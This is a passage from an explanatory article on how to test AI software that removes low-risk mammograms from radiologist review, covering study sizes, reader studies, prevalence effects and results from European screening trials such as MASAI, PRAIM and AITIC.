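A tighter margin requires a larger study. Even if the software lost no detected cancers, a study would need about 60 cancers to rule out a loss of 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, and about 300 to rule out a loss of one point. At a prevalence of 0.7%, that means roughly 8,600 and 43,000 exams, respectively, so makers will prefer the smaller study.

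Bernstein and colleagues leave the size of the margin to a wider group that would consider patients' preferences, the supply of radiologists, the law and how much risk an institution will tolerate. Whatever the margin, a rule-out device should always be compared with radiologists reading every exam. Under the 510(k) route, a new device could one day be compared with an older one instead. If each device is allowed to be slightly less sensitive than its predecessor, the losses could add up over several generations.

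## Reader studies and whether they are enough

A simulation reuses decisions that radiologists made years ago, so it can't show whether they would read differently with a shorter list. A reader study collects new decisions by having several radiologists read the same past exams under test conditions, with and without the software. Researchers then compare the results.

### Many readers and many cases

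The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) explains how makers of marking software should design a reader study. The guidance doesn't cover rule-out devices, but it is a useful model for them.

The company first collects past exams and establishes which patients had the disease, for instance from biopsies and follow-up. It usually includes a much larger share of cancers than a clinic would see, so that readers don't have to review thousands of healthy exams. The FDA allows this practice, known as enrichment, but advises companies not to pick cases by how well the software performs on them. The readers should resemble the software's future users, and the clinicians who determine the correct answers should not also be readers.

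In a fully crossed study, every reader reads every case with and without the software. In a cross-over design, readers see half the cases with the software and half without it, then swap the halves in a later session. The FDA recommends a gap of at least four weeks so that readers forget the images.

For each case, readers decide whether to recall the patient, then rate how suspicious the images look on a scale such as 0 to 100. Researchers calculate sensitivity and specificity from the recall decisions and draw an ROC curve from the ratings. The FDA recommends including a measure from the curve, such as the AUC, in the main analysis and reporting sensitivity and specificity as secondary results.

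The French company Therapixel used this design for MammoScreen, which marks and scores findings on mammograms. According to the FDA summary in Innolitics' *MammoScreen 2.0*, 14 radiologists read two-dimensional mammograms in one study and 20 read three-dimensional ones in another. Each study had 240 cases. With the software, the radiologists' average AUC rose from 0.77 to 0.80 in the first study and from 0.79 to 0.83 in the second. The FDA cleared version 2.0 in November 2021.

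The 14 radiologists in the two-dimensional study produced 3,360 readings without the software and another 3,360 with it. But these came from only 14 people and 240 exams, so the analysis has to allow for variation in both. In simplified form, the variance of the average change in AUC is

V_case/*N* + V_reader/*R* + V_both/(*N* × *R*)

where *N* is the number of cases and *R* the number of readers. The three V terms measure how much the software's effect varies between cases, between readers, and between particular pairings of reader and case. Adding readers shrinks the last two terms but leaves the first unchanged, which turns out to be a serious limit for rule-out devices.

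### What ratings add

An archive of recall decisions gives only one point on a radiologist's ROC curve, because it doesn't record how close the radiologist came to deciding the other way. Ratings do record this, so they can be used to plot the rest of the curve.

Researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands asked 12 radiologists to each read the same 150 mammograms. Biopsies had confirmed cancer in 75 of the women, and the other 75 had at least two years of negative follow-up. For each exam, the radiologists rated how likely cancer seemed from 0 to 100 and decided whether to recall the woman. The team designed the study to test whether the order of mammograms affects how well radiologists read them, but Mastrianni and colleagues later used the ratings to examine removing scans from radiologist review.

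To draw the curve, researchers count every exam rated at or above a cutoff on the slider as a recall, then move the cutoff from 100 down to 0. To account for the AI's removals, they count each removed exam as negative at every cutoff and redraw the curve.

A radiologist who starts to recall women more readily moves along the ROC curve for the workflow with software. Suppose removing scans lowers sensitivity from 85% to 83% at the old recall threshold. The curve shows whether recalling a few more of the remaining women would bring sensitivity back to 85%, and how many extra false alarms this would cause. If the total were still lower than before removal, the workflow with software would be better overall. A simulation that reuses radiologists' old decisions can't detect this improvement.

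In the Radboud data, Mastrianni and colleagues set the software, Transpara, to remove 55% of the healthy exams. They used the ratings of the sixth-best of the 12 radiologists, who had an AUC of 0.934, because averaging several readers' ROC curves has drawbacks. The curve with removal was better than the radiologist's but worse than the software's alone. The curve with removal stopped at a false-positive rate of 45% because a radiologist cannot recall a woman whose exam the software has removed.

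This was still a simulation, because the radiologist had rated all 150 exams in a set where half the women had cancer. The curve shows which combinations of sensitivity and specificity are possible after removal, as long as a shorter list changes only the radiologist's threshold and not their ability to tell cancers from healthy exams. It does not show which one the radiologist would choose.

### What changes when software removes cases

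A company could not use the study design for marking software unchanged to test a rule-out device. In the part of the study with software, radiologists would never see the removed exams, so information about those exams would have to come from the part without software, where radiologists read everything.

A reader study can measure lost detections more precisely than an archive because several radiologists read each exam. If 9 of 12 radiologists catch a cancer on an exam that the software would remove, removing it loses an average of three-quarters of a detection. An archive usually contains only one or two readings of that exam, so the result may depend on whether the original radiologist had a good or bad day.

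Each radiologist would also have to read a complete shortened list in one session and a full list in another. The usual cross-over design, which mixes exams with and without software in one session, would not work for removal because radiologists may respond to the make-up of the whole list.

Enrichment causes a further problem. Suppose the software removes 55% of healthy exams and no cancers. The share of exams with cancer would rise from 50% to 69% in a set like Radboud's, but from 0.7% to about 1.5% in a screening clinic. Radiologists might react quite differently to these two changes. The FDA guidance uses the term "context bias" for the general problem that readers may behave differently when disease is much more common in the study than in practice.

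Using a realistic prevalence would avoid this bias but require much more reading. A list with 75 cancers at 0.7% prevalence would contain about 10,700 exams. At a minute per exam, each radiologist would need 179 hours to read it once.

### How prevalence affects reading

In theory, radiologists should lower their threshold for recall when software removes exams. At Mirai's threshold of 0.20 in San Francisco, the odds of cancer among the remaining exams would be about 1 to 44, up from 1 to 131. A radiologist who still weighed missed cancers against false alarms the same way should then recall women on evidence about a third as strong as before. Fan and colleagues expect radiologists to lower their threshold, and to lower it further as the software removes more exams.

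Some experimental evidence suggests that radiologists respond to prevalence. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 test exams, 50 of them with cancer, to the normal work of a Boston hospital practice, spreading them over nine months so that the 14 radiologists wouldn't notice. Nine months after that, six of the radiologists read all 100 exams in a laboratory session of about three hours.

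| | Clinic, about 1% with cancer | Laboratory, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy exams flagged | 20% | 27% |

All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The rise in false alarms could be due to chance, but the pattern fits a change in threshold, in which readers who expect more disease call more exams suspicious.

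Earlier laboratory work by David Gur and colleagues, as Evans and colleagues summarise it, suggests the same. Changing the prevalence changed readers' confidence ratings but not their AUC. If this also holds after AI removes scans from review, radiologists would move along a curve like the one Mastrianni and colleagues drew, without becoming better or worse at telling cancers from healthy exams.

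The Boston experiment is weaker evidence about the size of the effect because prevalence and setting changed together, so the laboratory itself may explain part of the difference. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this but consider it impossible to change prevalence alone. Radiologists would notice at once if half the women in a real clinic had cancer, and reading thousands of healthy exams in a laboratory would take too long.

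The change in prevalence was also far larger than removal would cause. On average, the laboratory readers missed 6 of the 50 cancers, while the clinic had missed 15, so a roughly fiftyfold rise in prevalence led to a net gain of 60% of the missed cancers. Removal would at most have tripled prevalence in San Francisco at the thresholds discussed. Radiologists there therefore seem unlikely to catch 50% or 70% of the cancers they had missed, the higher figures Bernstein and colleagues used as illustrations. Even 30% may be optimistic, because Evans and colleagues used only cancers that were visible on the images, at least in hindsight, and some of those missed in San Francisco may not have been visible.

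The test exams raised prevalence in the Boston clinic from about 0.3% to 1%. Evans and colleagues thought this change was too small to affect how the radiologists read. If they were right, a similar increase from removal might have almost no effect, and the San Francisco clinic would lose nearly as many detected cancers as the simulation predicts. But they didn't test this assumption, and the Boston radiologists didn't know about the change. Radiologists using a rule-out device would know that the easiest exams were gone, and that knowledge alone might lead them to read more carefully or recall more women.

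Mastrianni and colleagues expect radiologists to recall a larger share of the exams they see but fewer women overall, and they cite a Danish before-and-after study in support. How far recall thresholds would move in an American clinic is unknown.

### Laboratory and clinic

Readers in a study know that no patient depends on their answers. *The "laboratory" effect* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2008) compared the performance of nine experienced radiologists in the clinic and in a laboratory study. In the laboratory, they rated mammograms they had once read in the clinic, mixed with a set common to all of them. On average, the radiologists performed better in the clinic and differed less from one another there.

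This result is hard to reconcile with the Boston experiment, where radiologists missed fewer cancers in the laboratory. The two studies chose their cases differently, which may explain some of the conflict. Together they suggest that laboratory sensitivity can't be used as a direct substitute for clinical sensitivity, and that it is hard to predict even whether the laboratory figure will be too high or too low.

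Recall rates in reader studies can also be far from normal. In *Radiologists’ Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, five experienced readers examined 200 cases. When the researchers set no limit on recalls, the readers recalled between 18.5% and 34.0% of cases, compared with about 10% at a first screen in Australian practice. The researchers suggest that the readers may have expected extra cancers in the set, and that they knew no woman would come back for tests. The readers also lacked earlier images and clinical history, which may have made them more cautious.

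These differences partly cancel out in a study of marking software, because the same readers work under the same conditions with and without it. They distort the results more in a study of removal. If radiologists recall too many healthy women in the laboratory, the software has more false alarms to prevent and looks more useful than it would be in a clinic. If they miss more cancers than usual, removing some of the scans that show cancer will appear to do no harm, because the readers missed those cancers too.

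A study could avoid part of this problem by using the Boston method, adding test exams to radiologists' normal lists before and after the software begins removing exams. Radiologists would read under ordinary conditions, and researchers would already know which added exams showed cancer. But each Boston radiologist saw only about eight test exams in nine months, so a study would need many clinics.

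A quicker but less realistic option is to stay in the laboratory and change only the mix of cases. FDA scientists have organised experiments of this kind. In *Impact of Prevalence and Case Distribution in Lab-based Diagnostic Imaging Studies*, Gallas, Chen and colleagues compared film and digital mammography in five reader studies with different shares of cancer cases, each with 20 radiologists. A maker of rule-out software could use the same approach to test how readers' thresholds change as the list gets shorter.

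### How many cancers a study needs

The software gives each exam one score, no matter how many radiologists read it. The 12 Radboud radiologists produced 900 readings of exams with cancer, but the study has only 75 observations for estimating how often the software removes a cancer.

Suppose the software removes none of the cancers in a study. If its true miss rate is *m*, the chance of this result with *n* cancers is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *m* that makes this chance 5%:

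*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If software misses none of 75 cancers, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is 3.9%. A perfect score is therefore compatible with software that removes about 27 cancers per 100,000 screening exams from radiologist review. Even if all 240 cases in a MammoScreen study had been cancers, the bound would have been 1.2%.

To bring it below 1%, a study needs far more cancers, especially if the software removes any of them:

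| Cancers removed by the software | Cancers needed for a bound below 1% | Consecutive exams at 0.7% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | about 43,000 |
| 1 | 473 | about 68,000 |
| 2 | 628 | about 90,000 |
| 3 | 773 | about 110,000 |

With only 299 cancers, software with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the permitted maximum, would fail the test about 78% of the time because it would remove at least one cancer from review. To give such software an 80% chance of passing, a company would need roughly 1,900 cancers, or more than 270,000 consecutive exams.

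Targets for replacing one of two readers have been looser. Before their British test, Cushnan and colleagues calculated that 470 cancers would give them an 80% chance of showing that a good tool's sensitivity was within 5 percentage points of human readers' sensitivity.

Enrichment makes the cancers easier to collect, since a company can take them from several hospitals without processing every healthy exam. But radiologists still have to read the cases, and a study with 299 cancers, 299 healthy exams and 20 radiologists who read everything twice would require almost 24,000 readings.

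Dividing the work between two studies makes more sense. One counts the scans with cancer that the software removes. This requires no new readings by radiologists, so a company can do it on thousands of archived cancer cases. A smaller reader study can then examine how radiologists respond to the shortened list. A good result in one study can't make up for a poor result in the other. If the software removes too many scans with cancers that radiologists would catch, it is unsafe even if the reader study goes well.

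### Can retrospective evidence be enough?

No researcher cited here claims that retrospective studies alone should be enough to put a rule-out device on the market. The arguments for relying on such studies mostly come from work on other kinds of software and equipment.

One argument is that trials take too long. In its guidance, the FDA accepts that testing in real clinical conditions may be impractical when a disease is very rare, and treats an enriched reader study as a possible substitute. *Evaluation of Digital Breast Tomosynthesis as Replacement of Full-Field Digital Mammography* (Badano, Graff and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the burden with a company's study of three-dimensional mammography, which took about four years and involved seven clinical sites, 326 women and 31 radiologists.

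Badano and colleagues, who work at the FDA, repeated that study in about five months, using computer models in place of both the women and the radiologists. Three-dimensional images performed better overall in both studies. But for small calcium deposits, the AUC rose by 0.027 in the computer version and fell by 0.047 among the human readers, although the fall could be due to chance. A faster method can produce the same main result as the original and still be wrong about a particular type of lesion.

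Trials are expensive, which is a good reason to look for alternatives, but an alternative may not measure the same thing. The four-year study included extra cancer cases and a panel of readers, and it did not follow patients to see whether they benefited. Reader studies save the most time when suitable exams already exist.

New software versions are a stronger argument against requiring a trial every time. Cushnan and colleagues accept that a trial could evaluate the technology initially, but they consider it impractical to run one for every vendor, version and prototype. For software that assists a radiologist, the FDA has already accepted an update without a new reader study. Therapixel ran its two-dimensional reader study on MammoScreen 1.0, then used tests of the software alone to show that version 2.0 was not inferior.

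That approach is riskier for removal, because two versions with the same AUC can remove different cancers. One might remove cancers that most radiologists miss anyway, while the other removes cancers that nearly all would catch. A maker should therefore run both versions on the same archive, with thresholds fixed in advance, and compare the removed cancers one by one. This comparison seems reasonable for an update if earlier research has shown how radiologists behave when the software removes a similar share of exams, but it doesn't help with the first version.

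The maker would also have to avoid tuning each version to the same test cases. In its guidance, the FDA discourages reusing test data after further training. If a company wants to reuse cases, the agency recommends drawing them at random from a growing collection, limiting how often each one appears, and showing developers only summary results.

Another argument for archives is their size. The Norwegian study of a million exams included about 80 times as many detected cancers as the Radboud study, so it can reveal rare but serious mistakes that a small study would probably miss.

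But a larger archive reduces only random error. If radiologists would recall more women after the AI removes scans, the assumption that they wouldn't remains wrong however many exams the archive holds. The largest archives are also European. The FDA expects companies to explain why foreign data reflect American patients, medical practice and clinicians' competence. That would be difficult with data from places where two radiologists read each exam and recall far fewer women than in the United States.

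The main objection is that retrospective data don't show how people behave. Cushnan and colleagues make this point about software that replaces one of two readers. When their tool flagged a cancer that both human readers had missed, nobody could know whether the radiologists at arbitration would have agreed to recall the woman. They recommend "virtual clinical trials", in which radiologists work through past cases with the software's results.

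The objection is somewhat weaker for software that only removes exams, because nobody has to decide whether to trust a new warning. The main uncertainty is how the radiologist's threshold changes, and an ROC curve from a reader study can show the range of possible results. But a few laboratory sessions are unlikely to capture how radiologists' attention, speed and trust in the software could also change over months of use.

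Critics also argue that retrospective studies leave out the clinic's workflow. Some of this problem disappears with full removal under single reading, because there is no arbitration. Poor-quality images are still a concern, because if software clears a blurred mammogram, no radiologist will ask for another one. Cushnan and colleagues recommend testing software on the full range of images that clinics produce, and they suggest building a special set of technically inadequate ones. Researchers can do both with archived exams, so better-designed retrospective studies could address this concern.

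The lack of patient outcomes is harder to fix. An archive can show that the software would have removed scans showing 107 cancers that Norwegian radiologists found, but not what would have happened to the women if nobody had found those cancers then. Some tumours might have grown little before the next screen, while others might have spread. The women received treatment soon after the original screen, so the archive has no record of the effects of a delay. Researchers can estimate the harm with models of tumour growth, but the estimate depends on the model.

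A prospective study can follow women whose exams nobody read. But Cushnan and colleagues note that British trials would have to run for at least three years to count interval cancers and cancers found at the next screen. Measuring deaths from breast cancer would take longer. Abulibdeh and colleagues nevertheless want makers of AI devices to run outcome trials.

Fan and colleagues think expected utility, calculated from large retrospective datasets, could serve as supporting evidence for a rule-out device. But they warn that even a clear improvement in expected utility may not be enough to demonstrate safety and effectiveness, because regulators should also consider changes in radiologists' thresholds and how closely their decisions agree with the software's results. Cushnan and colleagues similarly suggest that the British programme start with a retrospective test, followed by a virtual trial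 with readers and then a prospective evaluation.

For a first rule-out device, combining tests on past exams with observation in a working clinic is easier to defend than relying on past exams alone. Past exams can provide good grounds to reject software that removes too many detected cancers. Approval requires more evidence, because the benefit depends partly on how radiologists read the remaining exams, and the harm depends on how long the removed cancers go undiagnosed. Once a company had observed both in a working clinic, it could reasonably rely on past exams to test later versions.

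## Trials in working screening programmes

Several large trials in working clinics have reported good results, but none of the trials described here tested removing scans from radiologist review. In each one, at least one radiologist read every scan.

### Silent running in London

The safest design is silent running, in which software scores new exams as they arrive but radiologists never see the scores, so the software doesn't affect anyone's care. AIMS (AI in Mammography Screening), a British research programme, ran Google's software this way at 12 London screening sites between November 2023 and February 2024, while two people read each exam as usual. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,266 exams, 73 of them from women with cancer.

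Silent running mainly tests whether the software works in a real clinic. It was fast enough, typically finishing within 18 minutes of the screen, while the first human reading came about two days later. But the researchers had set its threshold on exams from around 2016, and it flagged far too many women in 2023. At one of the two screening services, it flagged 11.3% of women for recall, compared with 3.8% for the first human reader. The team reset the threshold after about two weeks. If a rule-out device's scores drifted upwards, it would remove fewer exams than planned, and if they drifted downwards, it would remove more, possibly including cancers. A clinic should check for this drift before it lets the software remove any exams.

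A silent test uses fresh exams but is still a simulation, because nobody acts on the results. Another part of AIMS shows how much readers' decisions can change the outcome. Using 115,973 archived exams, Kelly and colleagues calculated that replacing the second reader with software would raise cancer detection by 18% to 20% before arbitration. Warren and colleagues then asked 22 readers to arbitrate the disputed exams from two of the five services. The first reader or the software had flagged 44 of the 136 interval cancers, but the arbitrators upheld only 12 of those recalls. After arbitration, overall detection was 7.8 per 1,000 women with the software and 7.6 with two human readers, a difference that could be due to chance.

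### Before and after in Denmark

The Capital Region of Denmark started using Transpara, the product from the Norwegian simulation by Larsen and colleagues, in November 2021. From then on, one radiologist read the exams that the software scored as likely normal, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening* (Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues, 2024) compared 60,751 women screened before the change with 58,246 screened after it. Detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women, recalls fell from 3.09% to 2.46%, and radiologists did a third fewer readings.

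A before-and-after comparison can't separate the software's effect from the effects of everything else that changed. In Denmark, the median time since a woman's last screen grew from 845 to 993 days, which gave tumours almost five more months to grow. *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening* (Vejborg, 2026), a talk by the head of the programme, compares women with similar gaps. Among those who came back after 2.33 to 2.66 years, detection still rose from 6.4 to 9.6 per 1,000, so the longer gap probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

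The fall in recalls is less convincing. The programme recalled 2.5% of women in the previous screening round, so the 3.09% recalled just before it began using the software was unusually high, and some of the fall may have been a return to normal.

A later analysis by Lauritzen covers 270,974 women and includes interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screens. These made up 30.3% of all cancers before the software was introduced and 26.7% with it. The share fell because screening found more cancers, with the detection rate rising from 6.5 to 7.8 per 1,000 women. Together, these figures imply about 2.8 interval cancers per 1,000 women in both periods.

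### Two strategies for the same women in Spain

AITIC, a trial in Córdoba, came closest to testing removal. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, the trial applied two reading strategies in parallel to the exams of 31,301 women. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read every exam without software. In the other, the AI software Transpara scored each exam from 1 to 10 and labelled those scoring 1 to 7 normal. Two radiologists read only the exams scoring 8 to 10, with the software's help.

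The software strategy left 19,917 exams (63.6%) without a human reader. But two radiologists had read the same exams under the standard strategy, so no woman had to rely on the software alone.

The software strategy found 228 cancers and the standard strategy found 198. Together they found 252, of which 54 were found only by the software strategy and 24 only by the standard one. Eleven of those 24 were in exams the software had labelled normal, and the other 13 were in exams that radiologists had read with its help.

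Removing low-scoring exams from review caused 11 cancers to be missed, but the software's help with the remaining exams more than made up for this. A clinic could use either feature separately. If radiologists had used the software's help and also read the low-scoring exams, they would probably have found most of the 11 as well. AITIC is good evidence for using the two features together, but it doesn't show that removal is harmless.

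The package didn't reduce false alarms either, although that should be removal's main benefit to patients. The recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, a relative increase of 14.8%. The trial had set a limit of 5%, so recall can't have met the non-inferiority test, although Allegretto (2026) reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that it did. On the published figures, the software strategy caused about 190 more false recalls and found 30 more cancers, or about six false recalls per extra cancer. That is a good trade-off by any of the relative utilities discussed earlier.

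With 31,000 women, this paired design can detect a fairly small difference in the number of cancers found, because each woman serves as her own control. It can't compare the two strategies on interval cancers, because those are the cancers that both missed. It also can't show what happens to a woman with cancer when the software removes her scan from review, because the other radiologists recalled her.

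Two other studies used a similar design but kept at least one human reader on every exam. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026), two people in Aberdeen read all 10,889 exams in the usual way. Software then flagged 1,345 of the exams they had cleared for another look, which led to 55 recalls and 11 more cancer diagnoses. The workload savings, up to 31% in the main scenario, came from a simulation in which software replaced only the second reader. A coding error also kept the images of 4,992 women from reaching the software, a problem that a study of archived scans wouldn't have revealed. Such an error is dangerous if a clinic's computer system treats a missing score as a normal result instead of sending the exam to a radiologist by default.

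In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist paired with software found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists, according to the review *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*.

### PRAIM and the radiologists' choice

PRAIM, the largest of these studies, followed the rollout of Vara's software in the German screening programme, and some of the researchers worked for Vara. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023.

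The software put a "normal" label on the 56.7% of exams it rated least suspicious, and radiologists could see this label in their worklist before opening the exam. For the 1.5% it rated most suspicious, it warned any radiologist who cleared the exam. Leibig and colleagues had simulated this safety net, but this time radiologists could reject the warning. They saw it for 2,233 women and accepted it for 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses.

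Two radiologists read each exam, including those the software labelled normal. For each exam, each radiologist could use Vara's viewer or their usual viewer, which didn't show the software's results. An exam belonged to the AI group if at least one of its two readers used Vara's viewer.

This freedom introduced a serious bias. Some radiologists went through the exams labelled normal in Vara's viewer, then switched to their usual one for the rest. They switched because Vara's viewer at first couldn't enlarge all four images together, and because markings made in one viewer didn't display well in another at consensus meetings. As a result, 59.4% of exams in the AI group had the normal label, compared with 53.3% in the control group. The control group therefore had a higher proportion of women likely to have cancer, which made the software look worse at finding it.

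Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by weighting the exams. For each one, they estimated the probability *e* that it would end up in the AI group, given who read it and whether it had the normal label. In this method, called overlap weighting,

weight of an exam in the AI group = 1 − *e*

weight of an exam in the control group = *e*

If a pair of radiologists nearly always used Vara's viewer, *e* is close to 1 and their exams in the AI group count very little. Exams that were about equally likely to be in either group have the most influence on the result.

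| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found per 1,000, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls per 1,000, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, the gain in cancers found was 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), and there were slightly fewer recalls. The adjustment more than doubled the gain in detection and reversed the difference in recalls. The adjustment may well be right, since the bias was real and the researchers understood its cause, but the result depends on the two adjustment factors capturing every important reason for switching viewers. As a check, the team ran the same analysis on a placebo that should have had no effect, and the estimate was 0.8% (interval −9.9% to 11.6%). This is reassuring, but the wide interval leaves room for some remaining bias.

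Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the exams labelled normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls would have been 15% lower. As in AITIC, the loss from removal is hard to see because the combined result includes the gain from a second function, here the safety net. Removal would have missed 20 cancers in the AI group, while the safety net added 204, and a clinic could use the safety net without removing any exams from review.

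Removing the 59% of exams labelled normal would have cut reading time by only about 46%, because radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on each of these exams and 67 seconds on each of the others.

### The randomised trial in Sweden

Random assignment avoids the problems of timing and choice, because only chance decides which women get the software. MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without Transpara between April 2021 and December 2022. In the software group, one radiologist read exams that Transpara scored 1 to 9 and two read those it scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* describes. The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists. In the control group, two radiologists read every exam without the software.

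The main question was whether the software group would have more interval cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 per 1,000 women over two years, compared with 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to rule out a 20% increase, and the upper limit of the interval, an 18% increase, was just below that. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, and an earlier analysis found that radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the software group.

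The trial doesn't establish that AI reduced interval cancers, although news reports, including ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), described the result as a 12% reduction. There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.41). The small numbers also made the trial's test hard to pass. If both groups had had the same rate, the upper end of the confidence interval would have been about 1.35 and the trial would have failed.

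Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, a statistically significant increase, but one that is hard to interpret. Screening found 338 cancers in the software group and 262 in the control group, a difference of 76, yet the software group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, so most of the extra ones probably have undiagnosed counterparts in the control group. Some of these will turn up at the next screen, in which case earlier detection may have helped women in the software group. Others might never have caused any harm, and detecting such cancers raises sensitivity without benefiting the woman. Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that the team plans to study the next screening round.

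The MASAI trial is strong evidence that one radiologist with software can replace two for most exams. It didn't test removing exams from radiologist review. Gommers told ecancer that the results don't support replacing professionals, since at least one radiologist still has to read each exam.

### What radiologists found in the low-scoring exams

Radiologists read every scan, but three of these studies still provide direct evidence about removal because they reported how many cancers radiologists found in exams the software had scored low. A clinic that removed those exams from review would have missed these cancers, at least initially.

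| Study | Low-scoring exams | Cancers radiologists found | Cancers per 10,000 exams | False recalls per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 53,438 | 14 | 2.6 | 14 |
| PRAIM, AI group | 154,891 | 20 | 1.3 | 94 |
| PRAIM, control group | 107,164 | 25 | 2.3 | 45 |
| AITIC | 19,917 | 11 | 5.5 | not reported |

These rates are low compared with the 62 cancers per 10,000 exams that radiologists found across all the women in PRAIM, so an exam with the normal label was far less likely than average to contain a cancer they could find.

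The last column is less favourable to removal. In Denmark, removing the low-scoring exams entirely would have avoided 201 false recalls but missed 14 cancers that radiologists detected, or about 14 avoided recalls per missed cancer. This is below the lowest relative utility that the Dutch data suggested (18) and far below the 111 that Fan and colleagues used for Norway. Danish radiologists recalled only 0.4% of the women in this group, so removal could prevent few false recalls. The German ratios are higher but also below 111. In Europe, the case for removing the last reader therefore depends heavily on the value of radiologists' time. The Danish programme would have saved about 3,800 readings, or 64 hours at a minute each, for every cancer missed.

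Vejborg reports that all 14 Danish cancers were new or had changed since each woman's last exam. Unlike the software, the radiologists had the earlier images. Vara's software does use earlier images when they are available, which may be one reason for the lower German rates, although the two programmes also set their thresholds differently.

The two PRAIM rows also differ. Radiologists found 2.3 cancers per 10,000 normal-labelled exams in the control group but only 1.3 in the AI group, where at least one reader worked in Vara's viewer. The difference could be due to chance, to radiologists choosing their usual viewer when an exam worried them, or to the label making them less careful. If the label did make them less careful, the count of 20 is too low, and some women in the AI group had cancers that were missed but that a radiologist without the label would have seen.

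### Why missed cancers take years to appear

The counts in the table leave out cancers that radiologists also missed. When nobody reads an exam, a cancer the AI missed can't be counted until symptoms or a later screen reveal it.

Follow-up must therefore last at least as long as the gap between screens. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its interval cancer results in January 2026. The Aberdeen study screened women in 2023 but needs three years of follow-up, which wasn't complete when its results appeared in March 2026. Eisemann and colleagues published PRAIM without interval cancer data, which they planned to analyse after two to three years.

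A trial that counts interval cancers but stops before the next screen would miss slow-growing cancers that were on scans the software removed and were only found at that next screen. In the AIMS archive, 336 women had an interval cancer and 789 had a cancer found at the next screen, though many of the 789 had no visible tumour at the first screen.

Interval cancers are also rare, so their rate is an insensitive measure of the harm from removing scans. In AITIC, 11 cancers were missed because of removal, or 0.35 per 1,000 women screened. If all of them had surfaced before the next screen, the added interval cancers would equal 20% of the rate in MASAI's control group, which is exactly the increase that MASAI was designed to rule out. A trial would need about 270,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 20% increase if the software made no difference to the rate.

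The software may have changed by the time a trial's results arrive, so the longest follow-up tends to describe an older version. MASAI tested version 1.7 of Transpara, and Denmark had moved to version 2.1 by February 2026. In a comparison of the two, the newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*). The newer version is therefore probably better for deciding which scans to remove from radiologist review.

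### How far the results apply to single reading

All of these trials took place in programmes with two readers. The finding most likely to hold in an American clinic is that low-scoring exams contain few cancers that radiologists can find. Taking these exams away from radiologists might miss slightly fewer cancers there, because a single American reader finds fewer cancers than two readers do. The recall rate is also higher in America, so there are more false alarms to prevent.

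Nine of the 11 cancers missed in AITIC because scans were removed from radiologist review were in three-dimensional mammograms, although fewer than half of the women had that type of exam. Eleven cancers are too few to prove that the software is weaker on these images, but the result is a reason for caution because many American clinics use three-dimensional mammography routinely.

The gains in detection are less likely to carry over unchanged to American clinics. In MASAI and AITIC, two radiologists read the most suspicious exams with the software's help, whereas an American clinic would have one. The German simulation by Leibig and colleagues suggested that a warning might help a radiologist more when there is no second reader, but these trials didn't test that.

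MASAI's interval cancer result is the least applicable to AI that removes scans from review, because a radiologist read every low-scoring exam in the trial. A manufacturer can't use it to argue that leaving those exams unread is safe.

### Testing removal where only one radiologist reads

A European programme can go from two readers to one and check the results before considering zero, but an American clinic can't take this intermediate step because it starts with one reader. In a randomised trial there, women in the removal group would lose their only human reading. They would have fewer false alarms, but much of the benefit from saved time would go to the clinic. An ethics committee could reasonably ask for better evidence of safety before approving such a trial.

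American clinics have already used AI scores in less risky ways. *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* describes a clinic for disadvantaged patients that used Mirai, the model from the San Francisco simulation, to speed up follow-up for the women most likely to have cancer. In this kind of triage, an error can make a woman wait longer, but a radiologist still reads her scan.

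A paired trial like AITIC would be the easiest to justify. One radiologist would read every exam as usual, and another would read only the shortened list. At AITIC's removal rate, this would require just 36% more readings than normal screening. But the second radiologist would know that a colleague was reading every exam, and might read differently as a result.

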